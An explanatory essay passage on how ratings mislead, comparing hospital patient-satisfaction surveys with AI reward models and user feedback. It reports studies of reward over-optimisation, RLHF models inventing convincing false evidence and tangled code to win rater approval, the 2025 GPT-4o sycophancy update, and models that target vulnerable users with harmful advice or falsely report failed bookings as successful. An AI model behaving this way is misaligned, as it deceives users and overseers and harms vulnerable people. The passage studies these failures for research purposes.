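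Quality can even fall if whatever raises the rating does harm, as an unnecessary antibiotic might. The formula can't account for this, because in it expected quality always rises with the rating. Gao and colleagues note that if true quality falls as the score rises, either the formula's assumptions are wrong or something else is also happening.

Some errors in a score do no harm, however strongly a model is trained to raise it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that equals true quality plus a constant. A rater who is equally generous to every answer makes this kind of error, but one who is generous only to flattering answers teaches a model to flatter. The harm depends on whether the error favours some kinds of behaviour over others, which a high correlation between score and quality before training doesn't show.

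### Payment for HCAHPS scores

*Patient-Satisfaction Surveys on a Scale of 0 to 10* (Junewicz and Youngner, 2015) describes how Medicare came to tie hospital payments to HCAHPS, the national survey of American hospital patients. A 2005 law required hospitals to submit survey data to receive full Medicare payment, and Medicare began publishing the results in 2008. The Affordable Care Act then made payment depend on the scores themselves. Medicare now withholds 2% of its basic payments to hospitals and redistributes the money according to a performance score, a quarter of which comes from HCAHPS, so a hospital can get back more or less than was withheld.

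Junewicz and Youngner argue in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report* that hospitals respond by "teaching to the test". In the HCAHPS survey, patients report how often the area around their room was quiet at night. A nurse they quote explains that closing the door and turning out the lights is no longer enough. Nurses must also tell patients that they are doing it to keep the hospital quiet, so that patients remember this when they reach the question.

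They also describe a hospital with a reputation for medical excellence but poor survey scores. It did nothing about the scores until they became public, then put all its employees through "caregiver" training. By 2012, its scores had risen by 26 percentiles, to the 92nd. Patients' answers may have changed much less than that suggests, because survey scores bunch so closely together.

The critics concede that such training may have made staff more helpful as well as better at prompting patients. The harm from teaching to the test seems to depend on the question. HCAHPS also includes a question about whether staff said what a new medicine was for and described its side effects. A nurse who explains a medicine only to raise the score still gives the patient that information, while telling patients that the ward is quiet does not reduce the noise.

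### Unnecessary treatment

The more serious charge is that the pursuit of high scores leads doctors to practise bad medicine. Junewicz and Youngner's main evidence is a survey in which doctors described their own behaviour. In it, 48.1% said that they "always" or "often" gave inappropriate care because of patient satisfaction surveys. The doctors also reported what they had done:

| Inappropriate care | Doctors who reported it |
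|---|---|
| Ordered tests | 55% |
| Prescribed antibiotics | 51.1% |
| Prescribed narcotics | 48.1% |
| Admitted patients to hospital | 33.6% |
| Performed procedures | 17.6% |

These figures are alarming, but they don't show how much prescribing would fall if the surveys disappeared. A doctor who prescribed one needless antibiotic in a year could answer the same way as one who did it daily. Doctors who resent the surveys may have been more likely to take part, and blaming a survey is more comfortable than admitting to a habit or to a wish to end an awkward conversation. But few doctors like admitting to inappropriate care, which might lower the figures.

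The critics also worry that doctors will avoid giving bad news. They cite a study in which cancer patients who wrongly believed that chemotherapy would probably cure them gave their doctors higher marks for communication. Patients may well give honest doctors lower ratings, but hopeful people may also rate everyone more generously, or a warm doctor may leave patients hopeful without having misled them. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to be frank or vague, so it can't separate these explanations.

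Junewicz and Youngner also cite the extra admissions and spending that Fenton and colleagues found among satisfied patients, although illness may explain some of the difference. Defenders of the surveys can point to the more favourable review by Anhang Price and colleagues, and to Sanghavi's finding that needless treatment wasn't associated with better ratings. If needless treatment doesn't raise a doctor's average rating, payment for scores gives doctors little reason to provide it.

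That reply addresses only half of the criticism, because doctors who believe that refusing a request would cost them money may give in even if they are wrong. The doctors' accounts and Sanghavi's results could therefore both be accurate. If so, better information for doctors might help more than a new questionnaire.

HCAHPS used to ask patients how often staff had controlled their pain well and done everything they could to help with it. CMS removed these answers from the payment formula starting in fiscal year 2018 because it was concerned that they pressured doctors to prescribe opioids. It replaced the questions with new ones about whether staff had talked to patients about pain, and later dropped those too. Removing the incentive was reasonable even without proof that opioids raised scores, because the belief that they did was enough to do harm. But hospitals that neglect patients' pain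 now lose no money for it in this part of the formula.

### Reward over-optimisation

AI training puts much more pressure on scores than a hospital payment scheme does. A hospital gets its survey results a few times a year, whereas a model in training can try thousands of answers and get a score for each. *Reward over-optimisation* occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers, judged independently, levels off or falls.

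Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers, then used these to improve a language model's answers in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. With both methods, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

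For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n equals ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. α is how quickly quality improves at first, and β is how quickly over-optimisation reduces that improvement. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 raises d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75, although the small reward model would give the result a higher score.

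Gao and colleagues worked out the curve from values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it held up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve afterwards. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small models did little better than chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had much the same effect as stopping training early, although this may have depended on their settings.

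More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a newer and much larger reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. A developer who keeps pushing the model further from its original behaviour without collecting more comparisons therefore gains nothing, and risks over-optimisation. In the simplest form of the law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

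The evidence for diminishing returns is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest reward models, a curve in log M fitted the results about as well as the square root (explaining 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2%), and slightly better when the labels contained random errors. For the largest, the square root fitted significantly better. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

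Both studies used another AI model as the gold-standard rater, so they measured how badly a reward model can mispredict the rater's judgments. They couldn't measure how badly the rater misjudges quality, which is a large part of the problem. If people favour confident errors, a reward model that copied their judgments perfectly would also reward those errors, and collecting more comparisons wouldn't help.

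Some tasks have answers that researchers can check. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a model as it trained on legal reasoning. The table shows three early points in a run of 476 steps, with accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training:

| Training step | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

After training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The title describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy may come from noncommittal answers rather than false statements of law. A client judging by appearance would probably have thought the model was improving.

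One remedy is to collect new human feedback as the model changes, so that raters can mark down any trick it has learned. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller improvement. This remedy also depends on raters noticing the trick.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

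Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether raters notice errors. They had people judge language models' work before and after RLHF training on two tasks with known answers. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after reading the model's choice and its argument. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. For the passage task, the researchers tried two reward models, one built for the task and one trained on general chatbot preferences.

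| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved more of the models' work after training, although it was hardly more often correct. In the first row, they made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin. They seemed to be trying as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs after training. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that supported the wrong answer. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try.

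The result became a standard example of what ordinary RLHF can do, but later work has weakened it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86–88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the passage. In most of the examples, then, the model lacked the information to answer and the reward model couldn't check what it said, so the model had little to learn except how to sound right.

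Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the passages with the general reward, using full passages and a newer language model that reasoned step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, but their follow-up doesn't quite support this. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore have removed part of the problem.

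Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many developers shorten texts to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to read it. The second argument is partly convincing, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would get through a fifth of that in three minutes. But it doesn't explain why the model that had to answer the questions saw so little of the text.

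Nobody has repeated the part of the experiment with human raters, and the critics didn't retrain the programming model, where the cuts were less severe. So the experiment still shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people who are trying to catch them, but it is poor evidence that this happens whenever developers use RLHF competently. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider the danger better established when the feedback comes from users than when it comes from paid annotators.

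### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

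OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

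A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that training combines two rewards:

total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × thumbs reward

Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The honest answer scores 1 point higher on the main reward, and the flattering answer scores 2 points higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's overall lead is 1 − 3w. It leads by 0.1 when w is 0.3 and trails by 0.2 when w is 0.4, so a change in weights that looks modest to a developer might teach the model to flatter where it used to be honest. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights and calls its explanation an early assessment, so we don't know how much the thumbs reward was to blame.

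OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

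The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the update had trained the model partly on those same thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery during training, they will reward it again in the test. A test can expose this kind of failure only if it measures something the training didn't reward, in this case the testers' unease.

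OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try updates early. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should reduce advice that users come to regret, but it should have less effect on flattery they continue to enjoy.

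OpenAI's account describes one update that changed many things at once. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, from a live chatbot whose users could mark a message with a "Love" reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the reward model no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Love reactions rose with the weight. But the version with the heaviest weight also began to end conversations for no good reason, perhaps because warm goodbyes attract Love reactions. The researchers found this problem by reading the messages, since it could not be seen in the count of reactions.

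### Harm that the average hides

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on user feedback can treat most people well and a few people badly. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other AI models. In one set of conversations, users brought personal problems to the chatbot. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged something harmful.

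The trained models learned to distinguish the two kinds of user by what users said about themselves. They gave harmful encouragement to the minority and kept giving appropriate advice to everyone else, even when the minority was only 2% of users. Training for approval favours this behaviour because it pleases both groups.

Such behaviour barely shows in averages. If a model gives harmful advice in nine out of ten conversations with the vulnerable 2% of users, and never to anyone else, only 1.8% of all conversations are harmful. A developer who read 50 at random would have a 40% chance of seeing none of them. Standard tests may be even less likely to detect the problem, because their questions contain no sign that a user is vulnerable. When the researchers ran published tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the models trained with 2% vulnerable users, the models scored no differently than before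 training.

The remedies they tried worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little about the harmful advice. Having another AI model remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. In one, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to detect.

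The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to be easy to exploit. The study therefore can't show how many real people would approve of harmful advice, or how clearly they would reveal that tendency. Williams and colleagues argue that a small number of such people is enough. They also expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

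## Correcting for who answers and how they use the scale

Hospital payers and AI developers can try to correct ratings before using them. A score depends on who answers, which groups each hospital or model serves, how respondents use the scale, and which answers the analyst keeps. Each factor needs a different correction, and some corrections can make the score a worse measure of quality.

### People who don't answer

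Most US hospital patients who are sent the HCAHPS survey don't answer it. The national response rate was 23% for people discharged between October 2024 and September 2025, ranging from 16% in Washington, DC, to 34% in North Dakota (HCAHPS, 2026). Presson and colleagues report a response rate of 12.6% for the Press Ganey survey in Utah, which was sent only by email.

A low response rate doesn't make a score wrong by itself. The size of the error is:

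error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

The average HCAHPS hospital had a top-box score of 72% for its overall rating. If only 62% of nonrespondents would have given a top-box rating, the true figure would be about 64%. If nonrespondents would have answered as respondents did, there would be no error at any response rate. An error of the same size at every hospital would not affect comparisons between hospitals.

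Hospitals with higher response rates tend to have higher scores, but this may be because good hospitals get more replies. *Supplemental Items Reduce HCAHPS Response Rates* (Beckett, Hambarsoomian and colleagues, 2025) used a randomised experiment to test whether response rates affect scores. Adding questions to the survey lowered the response rate, but the response rate had no effect on scores. This suggests that losing patients who give up on a long form does not bias the scores. It is much weaker evidence about people who would ignore a form of any length, and they are probably most of the 77% who did not respond.

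HCAHPS adjusts for how soon each patient replied compared with others in the same month. A patient who replies when 20% of the sample has answered is about 3 percentage points less likely to report that nurses always communicated well than one who replies when 5% has. If people who never answer resemble those who answer late, published scores are too high, but nobody can tell from the replies alone whether they do.

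A better remedy is to get answers from more kinds of people. According to HCAHPS's *What's New* (2026), hospitals can now send the survey by email first and follow up by post or telephone. They must use the official Spanish translation for patients who prefer Spanish, and someone else may now answer on a patient's behalf.

How patients are contacted can change the scores they give. In 2021, CMS randomly assigned patients from more than 40 hospitals to one of six contact methods. It uses the results to adjust hospitals' scores, according to HCAHPS's *Mode & Patient-Mix Adj*. Because the assignment was random, differences in care can't explain the gaps between methods. The experiment is good evidence that the adjustment makes hospitals' scores more comparable, but it doesn't show which method gets the most honest answers.

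AI leaderboards that let visitors vote have no response rate, because nobody drew a sample. Collecting more votes wouldn't make the voters more typical, since people who enjoy testing chatbots may vote hundreds of times, while someone who uses a chatbot at work may never visit the site.

### Weighting underrepresented groups

*Post-stratification* gives each group the influence it would have if the sample matched the population. The weight for each person is:

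weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose programmers cast 80% of the votes on a leaderboard but make up only 20% of chatbot users. Programmers prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and other voters prefer it 40% of the time, so A wins 56% of the raw votes. Weighting the votes to match the user population, with 0.25 for each programmer's vote and 4 for each other vote, lowers A's share to 44% (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) and puts B ahead.

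This correction reduces precision, because the result now depends mostly on the 200 votes out of 1,000 that came from people who aren't programmers. By a standard formula, the weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of 308 votes.

Weighting also can't correct bias within a group. The non-programmers who voted chose to visit a chatbot leaderboard, so they may differ from most non-programmers. If non-programmers in general would prefer A 60% of the time, as programmers do, the true figure is 60%, and weighting has moved the estimate further from it, from 56% to 44%.

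HUMAINE avoids some of this because it recruited people to fill its demographic groups before weighting the results. Petrova and colleagues argue that unrepresentative samples can hide differences between age groups. But older people who sign up for paid online studies may still be unusual for their age.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested weighting on AI training data. They started with 3,000 tweets that people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech, then simulated two equally common types of annotator. Type B was more likely than type A to call a tweet offensive. A representative dataset had six labels per tweet from each type, and an unbalanced one had six from type A and three from type B. They corrected the imbalance by duplicating the type B labels.

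The correction worked for offensive language. A model trained on the duplicated labels predicted the share of people who would call a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on the representative data. Models trained on unbalanced data did worse, and their predictions deteriorated as the two types became more different. The models' accuracy on yes-or-no classification hardly differed, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the problem. Duplication didn't help overall for hate speech, which was much rarer, although it looked more promising on ambiguous tweets.

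Success was easier in the simulation than it would be in practice, because annotator type was the only source of systematic disagreement and the researchers knew every annotator's type. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics used to set the weights are related to the labels. Weighting by age, for example, would do little to correct for a disagreement between religious and secular raters of the same age.

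### Patient-mix adjustment

A hospital's score may also depend on the kinds of patients it treats. *Patient-mix adjustment* estimates what the score would be if every hospital had the same mix:

adjusted score = raw average − sum of [coefficient × (hospital's patient mix − national patient mix)]

Each coefficient is the average difference in scores associated with one characteristic. Suppose older patients score their care 4 points higher than younger patients do. If older patients make up 60% of one hospital's respondents and 45% nationally, the adjustment lowers the hospital's score by 4 × (0.60 − 0.45), or 0.6 points.

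HCAHPS (2026) adjusts for education, self-rated physical and mental health, language spoken at home, age, how soon the patient replied, and type of care (medical, surgical or maternity) combined with sex. For discharges from January 2025, it also adjusts for whether the stay was planned. It does not adjust for race or ethnicity. HCAHPS publishes its coefficients with the signs reversed and adds them, which gives the same result as subtracting the original coefficients.

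The table turns some of these adjustments back into differences between patients, in percentage points of top-box answers. The age comparison is for medical patients:

| Measure | Speaks Spanish at home, compared with English | Aged 18–24, compared with 85 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses' communication | +1.3 | −2.5 |
| Doctors' communication | +3.6 | −3.8 |
| Communication about medicines | +2.5 | +6.8 |
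| Overall hospital rating | +13.3 | −15.8 |
| Would recommend the hospital | +11.3 | −11.6 |

Adjusting for language takes 4.7 points off the overall rating of a hospital where 40% of respondents speak Spanish at home, compared with 4.5% nationally.

CMS says in its HCAHPS technical notes (2026) that the adjustment is meant to correct for groups' tendency to answer more positively or negatively. But a regression can't separate generous ratings from better care. Young patients give lower overall ratings than the oldest patients but more favourable answers about medicines, so they aren't simply harsher. Staff may explain medicines to them more clearly, or they may find the explanations easier to follow. In either case, the adjustment removes a real difference in what patients experienced.

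Adjustment can still be fair to hospitals, which shouldn't lose money because their patients are harder to please or treat. But fairness is a weaker argument for using the scores to measure care. To show that adjustment improves validity, researchers would need to find that adjusted scores agree better than raw ones with independent evidence, such as trained observers' assessments.

### The dilemma over ethnicity

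Zweifler, Hughes and Lopez (2010), in *Controlling for race/ethnicity*, examined whether California's health plans got low ratings because of the state's racial and ethnic makeup. They used CAHPS surveys from 123,272 members of commercial health plans, 9,952 of them in California. In California, 48.6% of members rated their care 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 53.9% elsewhere. Asian members gave the lowest scores in both places, and they made up 11.4% of the Californian sample and 3.3% of the sample elsewhere.

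California no longer differed significantly from the rest of the country after adjusting for respondents' ethnicity, age, health, education, gender, time in their health plan and which plan they were in. Most health plans operate in one state, so adjusting for each plan removes much of whatever distinguishes California's plans from others. The result therefore doesn't show that ethnicity explained the gap.

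A simpler check using the published percentages shows that giving California the other states' ethnic mix would raise its share of high ratings by only about 1.3 points, a quarter of the gap. White Californians were also less likely than White members elsewhere to give high ratings (50.5% compared with 54.5%), which a difference in ethnic mix can't explain.

Zweifler and colleagues explain the risks of both adjusting and not adjusting for ethnicity. If Asian members interpret the questions differently, not adjusting penalises plans with many Asian members. If Asian members get worse care, adjusting hides this.

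Adjustment hides more of the effect of worse care when that care is widespread. Suppose a minority group makes up 10% of patients nationally and scores hospitals 5 points lower than other patients do. At one hospital, the group makes up 40% of patients and gives scores 15 points lower, which pulls the hospital's average down by 6 points. Adjustment adds back only 1.5 points (5 × (0.4 − 0.1)), so most of the effect of that hospital's worse care remains visible. But if every hospital gave the group worse care, and the group's scores were 5 points lower at each one as a result, adjustment would remove the whole effect of having more patients from that group.

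Adjustment could even move scores the wrong way. In England, adjusting for ethnicity would raise the scores of practices with many Pakistani patients. But Pakistani viewers rated the filmed consultations more generously, so correcting only for rating habits should lower those scores.

Publishing separate scores for each group would avoid hiding worse care. Zweifler and colleagues favour this, and also favour accounting for ethnicity when comparing plans. But a group may have too few respondents to get its own score. HCAHPS publishes a hospital's results only if it has at least 25 completed surveys. Under the same rule, a group that makes up 10% of respondents would get a score only at hospitals with about 250 or more completed surveys. Separate scores also wouldn't show what causes a gap between groups.

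### Generous, strict and extreme raters

Researchers can also try to correct for how each person uses the scale. The simplest method is to subtract a rater's average score from each of their scores. This removes a rater's general tendency to score high or low, but it also removes real differences in quality if some raters got better material.

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that some annotators gave AI-generated images unusually high or low scores on average. Fewer annotators stood out once the researchers accounted for which images each person had rated, but a few still did, which suggests real differences in strictness.

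A preference for the ends of the scale is harder to correct. Suppose two groups of patients perceive care the same way, but the first rates good care 10 and bad care 2, while the second rates them 9 and 4. At a hospital where 90% of patients get good care, the first group's average is 9.2 and the second's is 8.5. At a hospital where only half do, the averages are 6.0 and 6.5. Preferring the ends of the scale raises one hospital's score and lowers the other's, so subtracting a constant can't correct both.

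Ahmedov and colleagues note that standard patient-mix adjustment can correct a tendency to answer positively, but when scores bunch at one end, it can't correct a tendency to give extreme answers. They followed earlier researchers' advice to combine scores into three bands, 0–6, 7–8 and 9–10. In the example, banding completely removes the difference between the groups. It wouldn't help if one group gave a 9 where the other gave an 8, and it discards any real difference between a 9 and a 10.

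### Anchoring vignettes

In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues described a correction called *anchoring vignettes*. People rate their own situation and short descriptions of other people's situations. Everyone rates the same descriptions, so researchers can use those ratings to work out how each person uses the scale.

Suppose two patients rate their own doctor's listening from 1 to 5, then rate a rushed doctor and an attentive doctor in two written cases:

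| Patient | Rushed doctor | Attentive doctor | Own doctor | Own doctor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 3 | Better than both |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 | Between the two |

Ben gives his doctor the higher score, but Ana's doctor has the higher score after the correction because Ana is a stricter rater. The method does not require the patients' age or ethnicity, so it can correct for differences within a group as well as between groups.

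The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people judge the vignettes and their own situation by the same standards. If gratitude makes Ben more lenient with his own doctor than with the fictional ones, this assumption fails and the correction will overstate how good his doctor is. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone perceives the same level of quality in each vignette, but a doctor who gives quick, firm instructions may seem efficient to one patient and disrespectful to another.

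Researchers can test response consistency where they have an objective measure. For example, if a clinic's records show that patients waited equally long for an appointment, their corrected scores for waiting should be similar. If they aren't, one of the assumptions has probably failed, or the patients care about something the records leave out.

Researchers can test vignette equivalence by checking whether different groups rank the vignettes in the same order. If one group ranks the rushed doctor above the attentive one, the groups aren't perceiving the same thing. A matching order is weaker evidence, because a group that sees more quality in every vignette will still rank them the same way.

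The filmed consultations in England show why one vignette isn't enough. Pakistani viewers were more generous mostly when rating the poor consultations, so a correction based on a good one would have missed most of the difference. The experiment didn't test whether correcting each patient's score would make it more accurate.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) tries something similar with AI judges, using known correct and incorrect answers to mark the two ends of a judge's scale from 1 to 5. Without the correct answer to refer to, the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60.

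The researchers used the second pair of figures to define the scale, but the judges rated the answers under study without seeing the correct one. This difference seems to violate response consistency. A fully correct answer might get a 3.91 and look well short of the top of the scale only because the judge lacked the information to recognise it as correct.

This does not test anchoring vignettes with human annotators, but such a test would be easy to run. A developer could ask every annotator to rate the same few answers, including a good, a mediocre and a bad one. These shared ratings would be most useful for correcting scale ratings and ties, where a rater's strictness matters most. The hard part would be finding anchors for qualities such as tact, because people may disagree about which answer is good.

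### Reports instead of evaluations

Asking people what happened, instead of how good it was, should reduce the influence of expectations. The HCAHPS figures offer some support for this. People who speak Spanish at home gave overall ratings 13.3 points higher than those of English speakers, but their reports about nurses were only 1.3 points higher. The difference between the youngest and oldest patients was also much larger for overall ratings than for reports about nurses and doctors.

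A ceiling effect doesn't easily explain this. Of these measures, reports about medicines had the most room to vary, with an average top-box score of 62%, but the gap between Spanish and English speakers was still only 2.5 points.

The Californian study, however, found a larger gap in reports than in ratings. Outside California, Asian members were 2.5 percentage points less likely than White members to give their doctor a high rating, but 12.4 points less likely to give high scores when asked how often office staff were respectful and helpful. Reports therefore don't reliably produce smaller gaps. The larger gap may reflect worse treatment by staff, or different standards between the groups for what counts as helpful.

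A smaller gap doesn't prove that a question is valid either, because the question can fail to detect a real difference in care. Reports are most convincing when they leave little room for judgement. "Did anyone tell you about side effects?" is easier to check than "How often did nurses listen carefully?", but a survey with only questions that are easy to check wouldn't measure whether the nurse was kind.

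### Discarding unreliable raters

AI developers often discard ratings that look unreliable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons between AI answers, excludes annotators who performed poorly, ratings far from the others, and comparisons on which annotators strongly disagreed. Agreement in the final dataset was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, which the paper attributes partly to the filtering.

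Some of that agreement comes directly from removing disagreement, so it isn't independent evidence of better data. This kind of filtering can also remove a minority view. Suppose 80% of annotators consider a type of joke harmless, 20% consider it harmful, and each annotator always gives the same answer. Two random annotators would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the developer discards anyone who usually disagrees with the majority, agreement rises to 100%, and the reward model's training data no longer includes the objections of a fifth of the annotators.

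Repeating items is a fairer test because it compares each person's answers with their own earlier ones. The annotators who object to the jokes would pass because they would answer the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small set of items to keep costs down. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but keeping genuine disagreements. A developer could then handle those disagreements with methods such as group-specific rewards.

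A very small set of repeated comparisons would miss many careless annotators. Suppose careful annotators change their choice on 20% of repeated comparisons, while careless ones choose at random and change it on 50%. If the developer repeats five comparisons and removes anyone who changes at least three, they would remove half of the careless annotators and 6% of the careful ones. If they repeat 20 and remove anyone who changes at least eight, they would remove 87% of the careless annotators and 3% of the careful ones. People may also remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

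Screening for consistency could still remove more of one group than another, for example if some annotators were working in a second language. In PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Screening is therefore less likely to have a large effect on any one group in that dataset, though they couldn't rule out small effects.

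Removing the less consistent annotators also made the harm labels in that dataset stricter, which may or may not have improved them. Researchers could test this by training one reward model on all the ratings and another on the screened ones, then comparing the two on requests whose dangers experts had established independently.
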